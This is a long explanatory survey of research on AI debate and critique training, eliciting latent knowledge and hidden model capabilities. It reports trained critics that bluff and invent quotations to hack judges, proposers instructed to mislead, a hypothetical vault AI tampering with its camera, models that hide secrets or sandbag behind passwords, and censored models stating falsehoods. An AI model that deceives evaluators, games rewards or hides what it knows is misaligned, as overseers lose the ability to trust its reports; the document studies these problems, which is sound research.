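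Word limits restrained this critic. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar peak accuracies, so the researchers pooled those runs. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, which fits the bottom row of the invented table. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

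Part of the critic's advantage comes from speaking second. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic can fit its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write one that withstands any attack. In the Qwen experiment, a rebuttal did not remove this advantage, because the critic spoke again afterwards. Google DeepMind's longer version instead ends with the proposer's rebuttal.

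Another rule made the critic's job harder by requiring the judge to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A critic can expose a broken step in a solution that still ends with the right number, and the judge then has to work out the answer for itself. Much of debate's appeal in theory is that the judge needs to check only one step, and this rule removes some of that advantage.

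### A weaker judge

To test when a rebuttal matters, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could seldom solve a problem by itself. The proposer soon hacked this judge when it worked alone. The judge resisted hacking for longer with a critique, and longest with both a critique and a rebuttal. Proposer accuracy was also lowest with the judge alone and highest with both additions. With a rebuttal, training against the weakened judge brought the proposer to nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge because it already resisted hacking without one.

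Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid critiques nearly always caught copying mistakes. The bluffs easily swayed the judge when it read only the critique, but it focused more on the mathematics when a rebuttal followed. This may explain why rebuttals helped here but not in the untrained debates, where critics were not rewarded for bluffing.

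### Players with instructions to mislead

The researchers also prompted some proposers to give a wrong final answer. With a separate prompt, they told some critics to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones.

At first the proposer followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned it in its visible solution. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more votes, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. With the normal judge, verdicts again stayed reliable for longer with debate than when the judge worked alone.

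With the weakened judge, the misleading critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist throughout training, and the judge accepted these claims. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer improved about as much as it did against a critic with normal instructions. As in the invented table, right answers still earned more reward than wrong ones even though the critic misled the judge.

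The test shows that the reward can override a prompt. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has learned to deceive, since such a model might give right answers during training to avoid being changed. Kenton and colleagues call their version a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misbehaviour for later work.

### Whether the critic has to learn

A critic that never learns can't learn to hack the judge, so developers could avoid most of these problems if a fixed critic worked as well as one that trains, but the evidence on this conflicts. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as critics without updating their weights. The proposer did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic must train together with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a critic that was only prompted provided most of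 the benefit and that optimising it added no measurable improvement.

The two experiments used their untrained critics differently. In the best-of-N procedure, an unoptimised critic supplies 50 critiques of each solution, and the solution's score is the judge's average over all of them. Averaging evens out lucky bluffs and missed errors. In Google DeepMind's debate training, each solution normally receives a single critique, so a bluff or a missed error affects the reward in full. This difference looks important given the follow-up comment's finding that averaging accounts for much of the benefit.

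Google DeepMind's proposer also kept learning from one question to the next, so with enough attempts it may find a habit that gets past both the fixed critic and the fixed judge. Best-of-N can't build such a habit because it doesn't update the model. Another result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that these habits carry over easily to new questions. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gains in mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, but the gains in reward from the judge carried over almost as well as before. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

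The critics' instructions also differed. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, while Google DeepMind's default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic conceded often at the start of training. A fixed critic with that prompt would have kept conceding, including to wrong solutions whose errors it had missed. The critic's ability may matter too. Sonnet was much stronger than its judge, and the debates between untrained models suggest that a critic without that advantage helps little.

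A proposer that learns seems the most likely reason for the conflict, because it is the only difference that would make a fixed critic less useful as training goes on. But Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their fixed critics, so it is unclear whether they failed from the start or only after the proposer had learned to beat them. Arcadia Alignment explains its own result similarly, suggesting that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the untrained one. Researchers could test this by training two proposers from the same starting point, one against a fixed critic and one against a critic that learns, with the same prompt and the same number of critiques per solution.

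## Human simulation: saying what a person would believe

The experiments with trained critics compare final answers with a key, so they cannot detect a critic that knows about a flaw and never mentions it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment theory organisation, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask the more general question of how to make a model report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. They explain the difficulty with a story about a guarded diamond.

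### The diamond and the tampered camera

An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't understand the vault's machinery well enough to operate it. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the video that the camera would record next.
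2. People rate such videos by whether the diamond looks safe, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

This works as long as the video shows what is in the room. But some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The videos would look perfect, so the search may select one of these sequences even though nobody designed the system to steal. The owner could install more cameras, but the search might find a way around those too.

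To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculation. It therefore has latent knowledge of the tampering, which the video doesn't show.

The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer, including clumsy thefts in full view of the camera, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

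### Two reporters with the same training record

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The last two rows of the table follow the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

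| What happened | What the video shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief took the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and hacked the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

People can label the first two kinds of scene correctly. Both reporters get those right, so they earn the same training reward. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the reward favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 100 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 9,900. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the problem remains without them.

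In another case from the prize results, a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that displays film of the untouched room. Over ten attempts, the screen goes up faster each time. The camera catches the movement in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports the theft all ten times. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth attempt, although that theft is almost identical to the ninth.

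Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain facts. They count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong, the model understands the question, and the model's own predictions depend on the fact it denies. They exclude borderline cases, such as whether a diamond with a few replaced atoms is still the same diamond.

### Ontology mismatch

Translation would be trivial if the predictor stored a single value for "the diamond is in the room". If it instead stored what is at each point in space, the translator would have to search those points for the diamond and convert its location into a phrase such as "in the robber's bag", but the rule for doing this would still be short. Translation is harder when there is an *ontology mismatch*, where the model represents the world in concepts that humans lack.

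For example, a predictor might model the world as atoms while its owner thinks about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this illustration useful but don't expect the mismatch to be so tidy. They also imagine a model that forecasts events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about internal structures so messy that people would not recognise them as concepts.

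Translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts diverge from people's, but simulating people doesn't get harder, because their concepts stay the same whatever concepts the predictor uses. Training could then produce a human simulator because it is the simpler solution. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for avoiding this outcome, many of them penalties on human simulators, and describes a counterexample to each main type.

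It is unclear how often real models have such alien concepts. Language models learn from human writing, so human concepts are at least somewhat useful to them. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought language models might reason mostly in familiar terms, or might become harder to understand as they improved. They could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

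### The flawed paper

Pfau's *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* applies the distinction to critiques. The input is a research paper with its code, perhaps written by an AI system. This paper claims to prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, cannot plan in certain tasks without writing out its reasoning. In the code, a small transformer fails at a planning task when it is allowed to produce only filler tokens instead of reasoning. A developer who trusted this result might conclude that a model could not scheme without leaving a written trace.

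But the result depends on the positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents the order of its tokens. With a different encoding, the planning task becomes manageable. The reviewing model has this information, but no human reviewer would mention it. A human simulator would therefore call the paper trustworthy, while a direct translator would report that the result depends on the encoding.

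Pfau considers this realistic because language models learn from code, papers and peer reviews. A future model could learn what reviewers tend to say, which papers they praise and which results last. It could then identify a paper that reviewers would praise but whose results will not last.

Suppose developers reward the model for critiques that convince an overseer to reject the paper. At first, the model writes critiques like those in human reviews, such as that the experiments are too small or the title is overstated. Some of these persuade the overseer, so training makes them more common and more polished. None of the critiques mentions the encoding, so the model never gets a reward for mentioning it.

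Pfau claims more broadly that critique training favours an extended form of human simulation. The critic may learn objections that no reviewer has made, but people may have been able to reach all of them with their existing concepts. The critic can keep producing new critiques without using information it represents in other concepts.

### Testing the argument

The argument about the flawed paper has four premises:

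- The model knows about the flaw before anyone asks for a critique.
- Its early critiques resemble human reviews, which don't mention the flaw.
- Training can reinforce only critiques that the model actually writes.
- Human-style objections earn enough reward that training has no reason to move away from them.

It is hard to establish that the model knows about the flaw. It might know that positional encodings affect planning tasks and understand this paper's code without having connected the two. Correctly predicting the modified code's output would be good evidence that it has the relevant information, but asking for a prediction could prompt it to work out the answer. Saunders and colleagues found a gap between detecting flawed answers and explaining the flaws, which makes unspoken knowledge plausible but doesn't show whether a model has it in a particular case.

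Pfau overstates the premise about early critiques. Pfau writes that the model initially gives no weight to describing the flaw, but a language model gives almost any text some probability, and the chance of success depends on how small that probability is. A better prompt can also raise it. Asking the model to list every design choice that might reverse the result would probably bring up positional encoding, because every researcher who works on transformers knows about it. This prompt works because people already have the category "design choice", but nobody would know what to ask for if the flaw involved an ontology mismatch.

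Reinforcement can quickly make rare behaviour common, as it did with the fake comments from the judge in Google DeepMind's runs without a critic. But faking comments works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on all of them, whereas the fact about positional encoding helps with only one paper.

A model with the general habit of stating whatever it expects to make a result fail would point out the flaw in the paper. If the model does this in some easy cases and the overseer confirms the flaws, training could extend the habit to flaws that the model would otherwise leave out. Training could equally reinforce the habit of writing better human-style objections, as long as those win the same cases. As in the training of the diamond's reporter, the reward doesn't determine which habit the model learns.

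A better judge could stop rewarding human-style objections. In the example, the encoding is the paper's only serious flaw, so an excellent judge would reject every complaint about sample sizes and titles. But then none of the critiques would be rewarded, and training would have no successful critiques to reinforce, so better judgement wouldn't help the critic find the strong objection. Pfau proposes searching for altered versions of the paper instead of asking for critiques.

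### Whether debate can teach the judge

A defender of debate can reply that the judge's concepts aren't fixed. In the case of the flawed paper, the judge hardly needs to learn anything, because anyone can run the modified code and see the result. A critic that mentions the encoding would win, and in self-play the critic and proposer share weights, so both can draw on the same knowledge.

In a harder version of the diamond example, the vault corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no one has discovered. In a debate, the critic could explain the effect and propose a measurement that would reveal it. The judge would then know about the effect, so an answer based on the judge's earlier beliefs would lose.

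Christiano and colleagues build up to this reply in stages, first suggesting that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others notices nothing. A reporter that gives the observer's answer would be wrong, so training would discourage it. But a reporter could instead simulate a very thorough person who checks all hundred. It would pass this training and still miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand.

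They then consider using debate and related methods to extend human understanding, and assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as intended. Their counterexample is that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps during training, may find useful ideas faster than anyone can teach them to people. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second could take far more computation.

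In an invented case, training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, the developer has another 20 available, and teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000. A reporter could then answer according to the best understanding people can reach with 20 units. It would appear correct on every question the developer can check but would still miss tampering that relies on the rest of what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter a human simulator too, although the person it simulates is much better informed than anyone alive.

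People might instead adopt the predictor's whole way of thinking, for example through a debate in which players propose entire models of the world and the judge tests them on data. But the model that predicts best may not include concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". The judge could then use that model to predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

The counterexample shows how debate could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible failure. They call the claim about cost only plausible and allow that someone might refute it. In practice, they would push debate as far as possible to improve human understanding and combine it with deliberately tricky examples.

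Also, the judge only has to learn enough from a debate to settle the dispute. Someone can learn that a camera is unreliable by watching it fail a test, without learning how its transistors work. The objection is strongest when no short explanation or test can settle the dispute. Buhl and colleagues' example of a researcher's sense of which projects are promising may be such a case.

### Whether a debater simulates its judge

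A debater does better if it can predict what will convince the judge, so debate training rewards at least part of what a human simulator does. But a debater has to predict what the judge will believe after hearing both sides, while the human simulator in the diamond example predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video.

Suppose the diamond is gone and both players know it, but a judge who sees only the video would say it is safe. The proposer still gets more reward for saying "stolen" if the evidence of theft convinces the judge more than half of the time. If the evidence convinces the judge less often than that, the proposer gets more reward for saying "safe". Training therefore pushes the proposer towards whatever the judge would conclude after a good debate.

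A trained proposer may still simulate a human, but one who has heard the best available objections. Debate also gives both players a reason to use their latent knowledge, because a player that knows how the theft happened knows where to look for evidence. By contrast, a reporter that imitates an observer needs only the video. However, the players gain nothing from knowledge they can't turn into a convincing argument.

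Replacing the human judge with a model can still reward persuasive arguments over truthful ones. The 2018 proposal used a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. Such a model might learn to recognise sound arguments, or it might learn to predict which arguments people accept, including unsound ones. Because its training labels are human verdicts, it is rewarded for predicting people's mistakes as well as their correct judgments. Using such a model is still worthwhile if people judge debates more accurately than they answer the questions alone, as they did in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories.

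### Models that copy a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the errors of a weaker supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were language questions, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

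They measured how much of a performance gap the larger model recovered, as Kenton and colleagues later did for debate. Here the gap is the difference between the small model's score and the large model's score when trained on correct labels. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On human preferences, the task closest to RLHF, models usually recovered only about a tenth.

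The strong models did copy some mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the strong model agrees with it on 80, they must share at least ten errors. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: the supervisor's quality and the training objective limit the strong model, and too much training makes it fit the supervisor's flaws.

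Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which seems encouraging. Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent on the language tasks when the weakest supervisor trained the strongest student. The method helped little or did harm in some other settings.

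However, Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment probably makes human simulation look less likely than it is. Their student models had no special training in predicting small language models, but future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably predict people very well. Human errors may therefore be much easier for them to copy.

### Truth in the activations of "quirky" models

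A model that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models from eight base models and twelve datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, when the prompt names Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The names don't refer to the two roles in a debate.

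They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover Alice's answers. On prompts with Bob's name, the best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75 per cent. The models kept a usable representation of the truth while they gave Bob's wrong answers.

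On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Probes of the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes of later layers behaved less predictably.

The hardest feature of the diamond problem is that the truth and the human's belief agree on every training example. The experiment leaves this out. Alice and Bob usually disagree about the examples used to train the probe, so a probe that detected Bob's beliefs would have failed in training. Mallen and colleagues also trained correct answers into each model directly, and people already understand all the facts involved, so their result provides little evidence about knowledge in unfamiliar concepts.

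### Work from 2025 and 2026

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. The researchers recovered it both from the model's outputs alone and by reading its internal activations. This shows that training can teach a model something it never states and that people can sometimes extract it. But because the secret was a single ordinary word, the experiment didn't test whether a model's knowledge can be translated into terms people understand.

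Other researchers train models to put activations into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that used a separate decoder. It instead trains an alternate persona within the model, which has direct access to the model's internal states. The decoder and the persona are both reporters in the sense of the diamond example. Access to the right information makes direct translation possible, but when developers can't check a reporter's answers, they still have to find out whether it translates or simulates.

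In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to change what the model learns about its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model will attribute the errors in its rewards to the evaluators described in training, and drop those errors when the description changes.

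In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned *s*, a value between 0.5 and 1.5 indicated in the prompt. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The model trained with such descriptions falsely agreed 21.6 per cent of the time and had an accuracy of 73.8 per cent, compared with 47.9 and 51.5 per cent for a model trained without them. Its results were averaged over nine training runs, of which six succeeded and three stayed close to the original model's tendency to agree.

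The task was also easier than the results suggest. If all values of *s* were equally common, agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same average reward as correcting it, and the description indicated when correcting it earned more. The model therefore had many examples in which the truth earned a higher reward, which it would not have if every available evaluator were fooled.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained models on politically slanted answers, with and without labels stating each answer's slant. When asked for unbiased answers, models trained with the labels gave even-handed ones 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for models trained without them. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted data, scored 82.0 per cent, though it refused to answer more often. The labels thus prevented a little less than half of the drop in even-handedness,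 as judged by a language model.

A model trained this way might report what it knows, or it might work out what the evaluator in the prompt would believe. In one-digit addition, a strict evaluator believes the truth, so both kinds of model give the same answers. They would differ on a question like the one about the hacked camera, where even the best evaluator people can describe would be fooled.

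## Elicitation and enhancement: drawing out knowledge or adding ability

When a trained critic points out a flaw that it never mentioned before training, it may already have had the knowledge to do so, or it may have learned how to find the flaw. *Elicitation* draws out knowledge or ability that a model already has, while *enhancement* adds knowledge or ability that it lacks. Critique training can do both, because a critique that changes the judge's verdict earns the same reward in either case.

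### Why the line is hard to draw

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines capabilities informally in terms of prompts. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. Greenblatt and colleagues admit that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may always exist.

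Many critiques fall between elicitation and enhancement. Suppose a plan sends a lorry full of camping stoves through a road tunnel. If asked, the model can say that these stoves come with gas cartridges and that the tunnel bans flammable gas. But it has never put the two facts together, so it objects to the plan only after training.

Both premises were already in the model, but it had never relied on the conclusion, so the objection was not latent knowledge in the sense used so far. The answer is less certain under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. The prompt "check the cargo against the tunnel's rules" would probably have produced the objection, but that prompt supplies part of the reasoning by specifying what to compare. A more useful question is how much reasoning it takes to get from what the model already had to what it now says. If a model counted as knowing everything that follows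 from what it knows, then anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them.

### Sampling the untrained model many times

One way to find out is to ask the untrained model for critiques hundreds of times. If the objection about the tunnel turns up now and then, training only has to make it more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this kind of test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

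The trained models did better than the untrained ones when each had a single attempt, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

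Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can do so. If critique training narrows a model's output in the same way, it could also suppress knowledge the model already has. A critic that used to mention the flawed paper's positional encoding once in a hundred reviews might stop mentioning it at all.

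The test can mislead because a model may get something right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model got the right answer to 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. They add that an astronomically large sample of random text would also contain a correct solution, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. Luck is a bigger problem with critiques. A model that lists 200 objections to a plan may include the right one without being able to pick it out, so the test should also check whether the model rates that objection above the others.

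Failure to find a critique is also weak evidence that the model cannot produce it. An objection that a model raises once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 128. This complicates the main reply to Yue and colleagues. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on a family of puzzles that it could not fully solve in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles before training and failed every time, its average success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000. Training may therefore have amplified an ability the model already had, although an ability that rare would have been useless before training.

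Other work suggests that whether a model can learn to solve a problem does not depend simply on whether correct solutions already appear in its samples. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models learned problems they had never solved, provided that the reward gave credit in finer steps. Conversely, in its own experiments, models failed to learn from some examples even though they sometimes earned a reward on them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often cannot succeed unless the original model already gives reasonable probability to the right outputs.

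### Learning to combine what the model has

The tunnel objection requires the model to join two facts, and experimental results conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do this. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill separately but almost always failed problems that required both.

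Practice at combining skills helps, but a model may need some preparation first. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could already do the individual steps. By contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught a small Llama model the separate skills, then used reinforcement learning to practise combining them. The model scored 36.9 per cent in a zero-shot test, against 10.5 per cent for a model that had only imitated worked examples of the combined task.

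How often a model succeeds by accident at the start of training may explain the conflict. A model that never completes a five-part chain never earns a reward for one, but it might occasionally complete a two-part chain. A critic could likewise stumble on the objection about the stoves, earn a reward, and move on to objections that join three or four facts. It could then build long arguments, which it couldn't do before, even though training had taught it no new facts. This looks more like enhancement than elicitation, and much successful critique training would probably work this way.

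### Looking at how the model behaves elsewhere

Another test is whether the model already acts on the flaw in other situations, as the code reviewer does when it avoids startswith() in its own programs. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that use a fact but deny knowing it. They kept the earlier model that gives hints about a secret word and added two more kinds. One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The other follows an instruction written in Base64, a text encoding, but never reveals what it says.

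To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that depend on the secret. The gender model got questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original model did little better than chance, while the secret-keeping model did about as well as the original model did when the researchers told it the user's gender.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. It did best when the researchers wrote the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue, or when they had it write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the gender and the encoded instruction, but much less often on the secret word. Reading the model's activations helped less, but did help in most settings. The same readings from the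 original model generally did not help, except that the original could already decode some Base64. This is strong evidence of elicitation, because the researchers recovered the information without further training and could not get it from a model that had never learned it.

These secrets were artificial, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied a case that nobody had built for research. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong. The same models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information. The researchers collected 90 questions with more than 1,500 supporting facts, taking the facts from an uncensored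 model and checking them with another.

Several methods made the answers more truthful, including having the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat, and fine-tuning it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle have added knowledge, but the examples didn't deal with the censored topics, so any additional facts about those topics must already have been in the model. Developers could use the same design with a critic by training it to be candid about one subject and testing it on flaws in another.

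No method removed all the false answers. However, when the researchers asked a censored model whether its own answers were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A model can therefore recognise a falsehood it has just written.

Behaviour is weaker evidence when nobody knows what the model has learned. A model might avoid startswith() only because good programmers do, without representing that "/safedir_old" would pass the check. *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* uses the term "implicit knowledge" for cases where a model is likely to take certain actions but almost never describes the reasons for them. Pfau's example is a language model trained on games played by the Go program AlphaGo. The language model might know that a move is bad in a way that no person could explain. If it later gives the reason, it may have put its knowledge into words, or it may have worked out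 an explanation that had no part in choosing the move.

The test can also miss knowledge. A model may know that a bridge design is unsafe but never have had to design a bridge, so there would be no evidence of this knowledge in its other behaviour.

### Seeing how little training it takes

If a few examples are enough to bring out an ability, they probably didn't create it. Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning to credit their proposer with greater latent ability than the judge, because it overtook the judge after a small amount of training.

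Greenblatt and colleagues tested the idea on abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. For the critiques, GPT-4 introduced a mistake into each of 3,726 correct programs it had written and explained what was wrong. A model's critique counted as valid if its meaning was close enough to that explanation, as measured by text-comparison software.

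On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The critiques also improved quickly but stayed well below the level the model reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to write the strong critiques through reinforcement learning, and imitating reference critiques does not produce equally good ones.

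Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the ability to solve others, even between programming and mathematics. This is better evidence of elicitation than fast learning alone, because a worked example in mathematics would teach a model little about programming.

Developers won't have good demonstrations of critiques that no person could write, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards alone. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts. After 50 rounds, it had recovered most of its hidden ability in programming and critique, as long as the locked model's initial answers were good enough. It recovered much less in mathematics, where its initial answers were very poor. A model locked to produce random text recovered nothing because it never produced a good answer to reward.

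Critique training faces the same obstacle, probably in a more severe form. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their weak models had learned by imitating the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. They had also trained the strong behaviour for the task they later tested, so it may have been easier to recover than knowledge a model has never used for that task. Finally, the reward came from comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, whereas a reward based on a judge's verdict could have drawn out an ability to bluff instead.

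The amount of training is an imperfect guide to whether it drew out something the model already had or added something new. A single example can teach a model a new fact, such as a certain tunnel's ban on gas, while some hidden abilities take more training to recover than others. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning, although both had the ability.

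### Telling that an answer is wrong and saying why

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem. If the model's ratings select better answers than its critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain.

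Suppose a model answers correctly half of the time. Two independent answers will both be right in a quarter of cases, both wrong in another quarter, and one of each in the remaining half. Choosing between them with perfect ratings would give a right answer 75 per cent of the time. If critiques expose 60 per cent of the wrong answers and a coin toss settles the other cases, choosing by critique gives a right answer 65 per cent of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points.

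Saunders and colleagues found that a model's ratings selected better answers than its critiques did for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading-comprehension test. As models grew, the gap between ratings and critiques may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it did not shrink on the summaries, and on RACE it moved the other way. A model's failure to explain the flaws it detects therefore depends heavily on the task. Addition is easy to critique because the critique only has to name a wrong digit and give the right one.

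Two features of the method could distort the gap. A person checks every critique, so a model can propose a flaw to which it assigns a low probability and get credit if the person confirms it, which makes critiques look better. On the summaries, a model might recognise who wrote an answer from the style and have learned that this person's answers are often poor. It would then rate the answer badly without detecting any flaw, which makes the gap look larger. The models were also trained only to imitate human critiques, so Saunders and colleagues thought them unlikely to write a critique that none of their human labellers would have written.

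Google DeepMind found a similar difference in a side experiment that trained critics with an answer key. A critic rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, while one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly.

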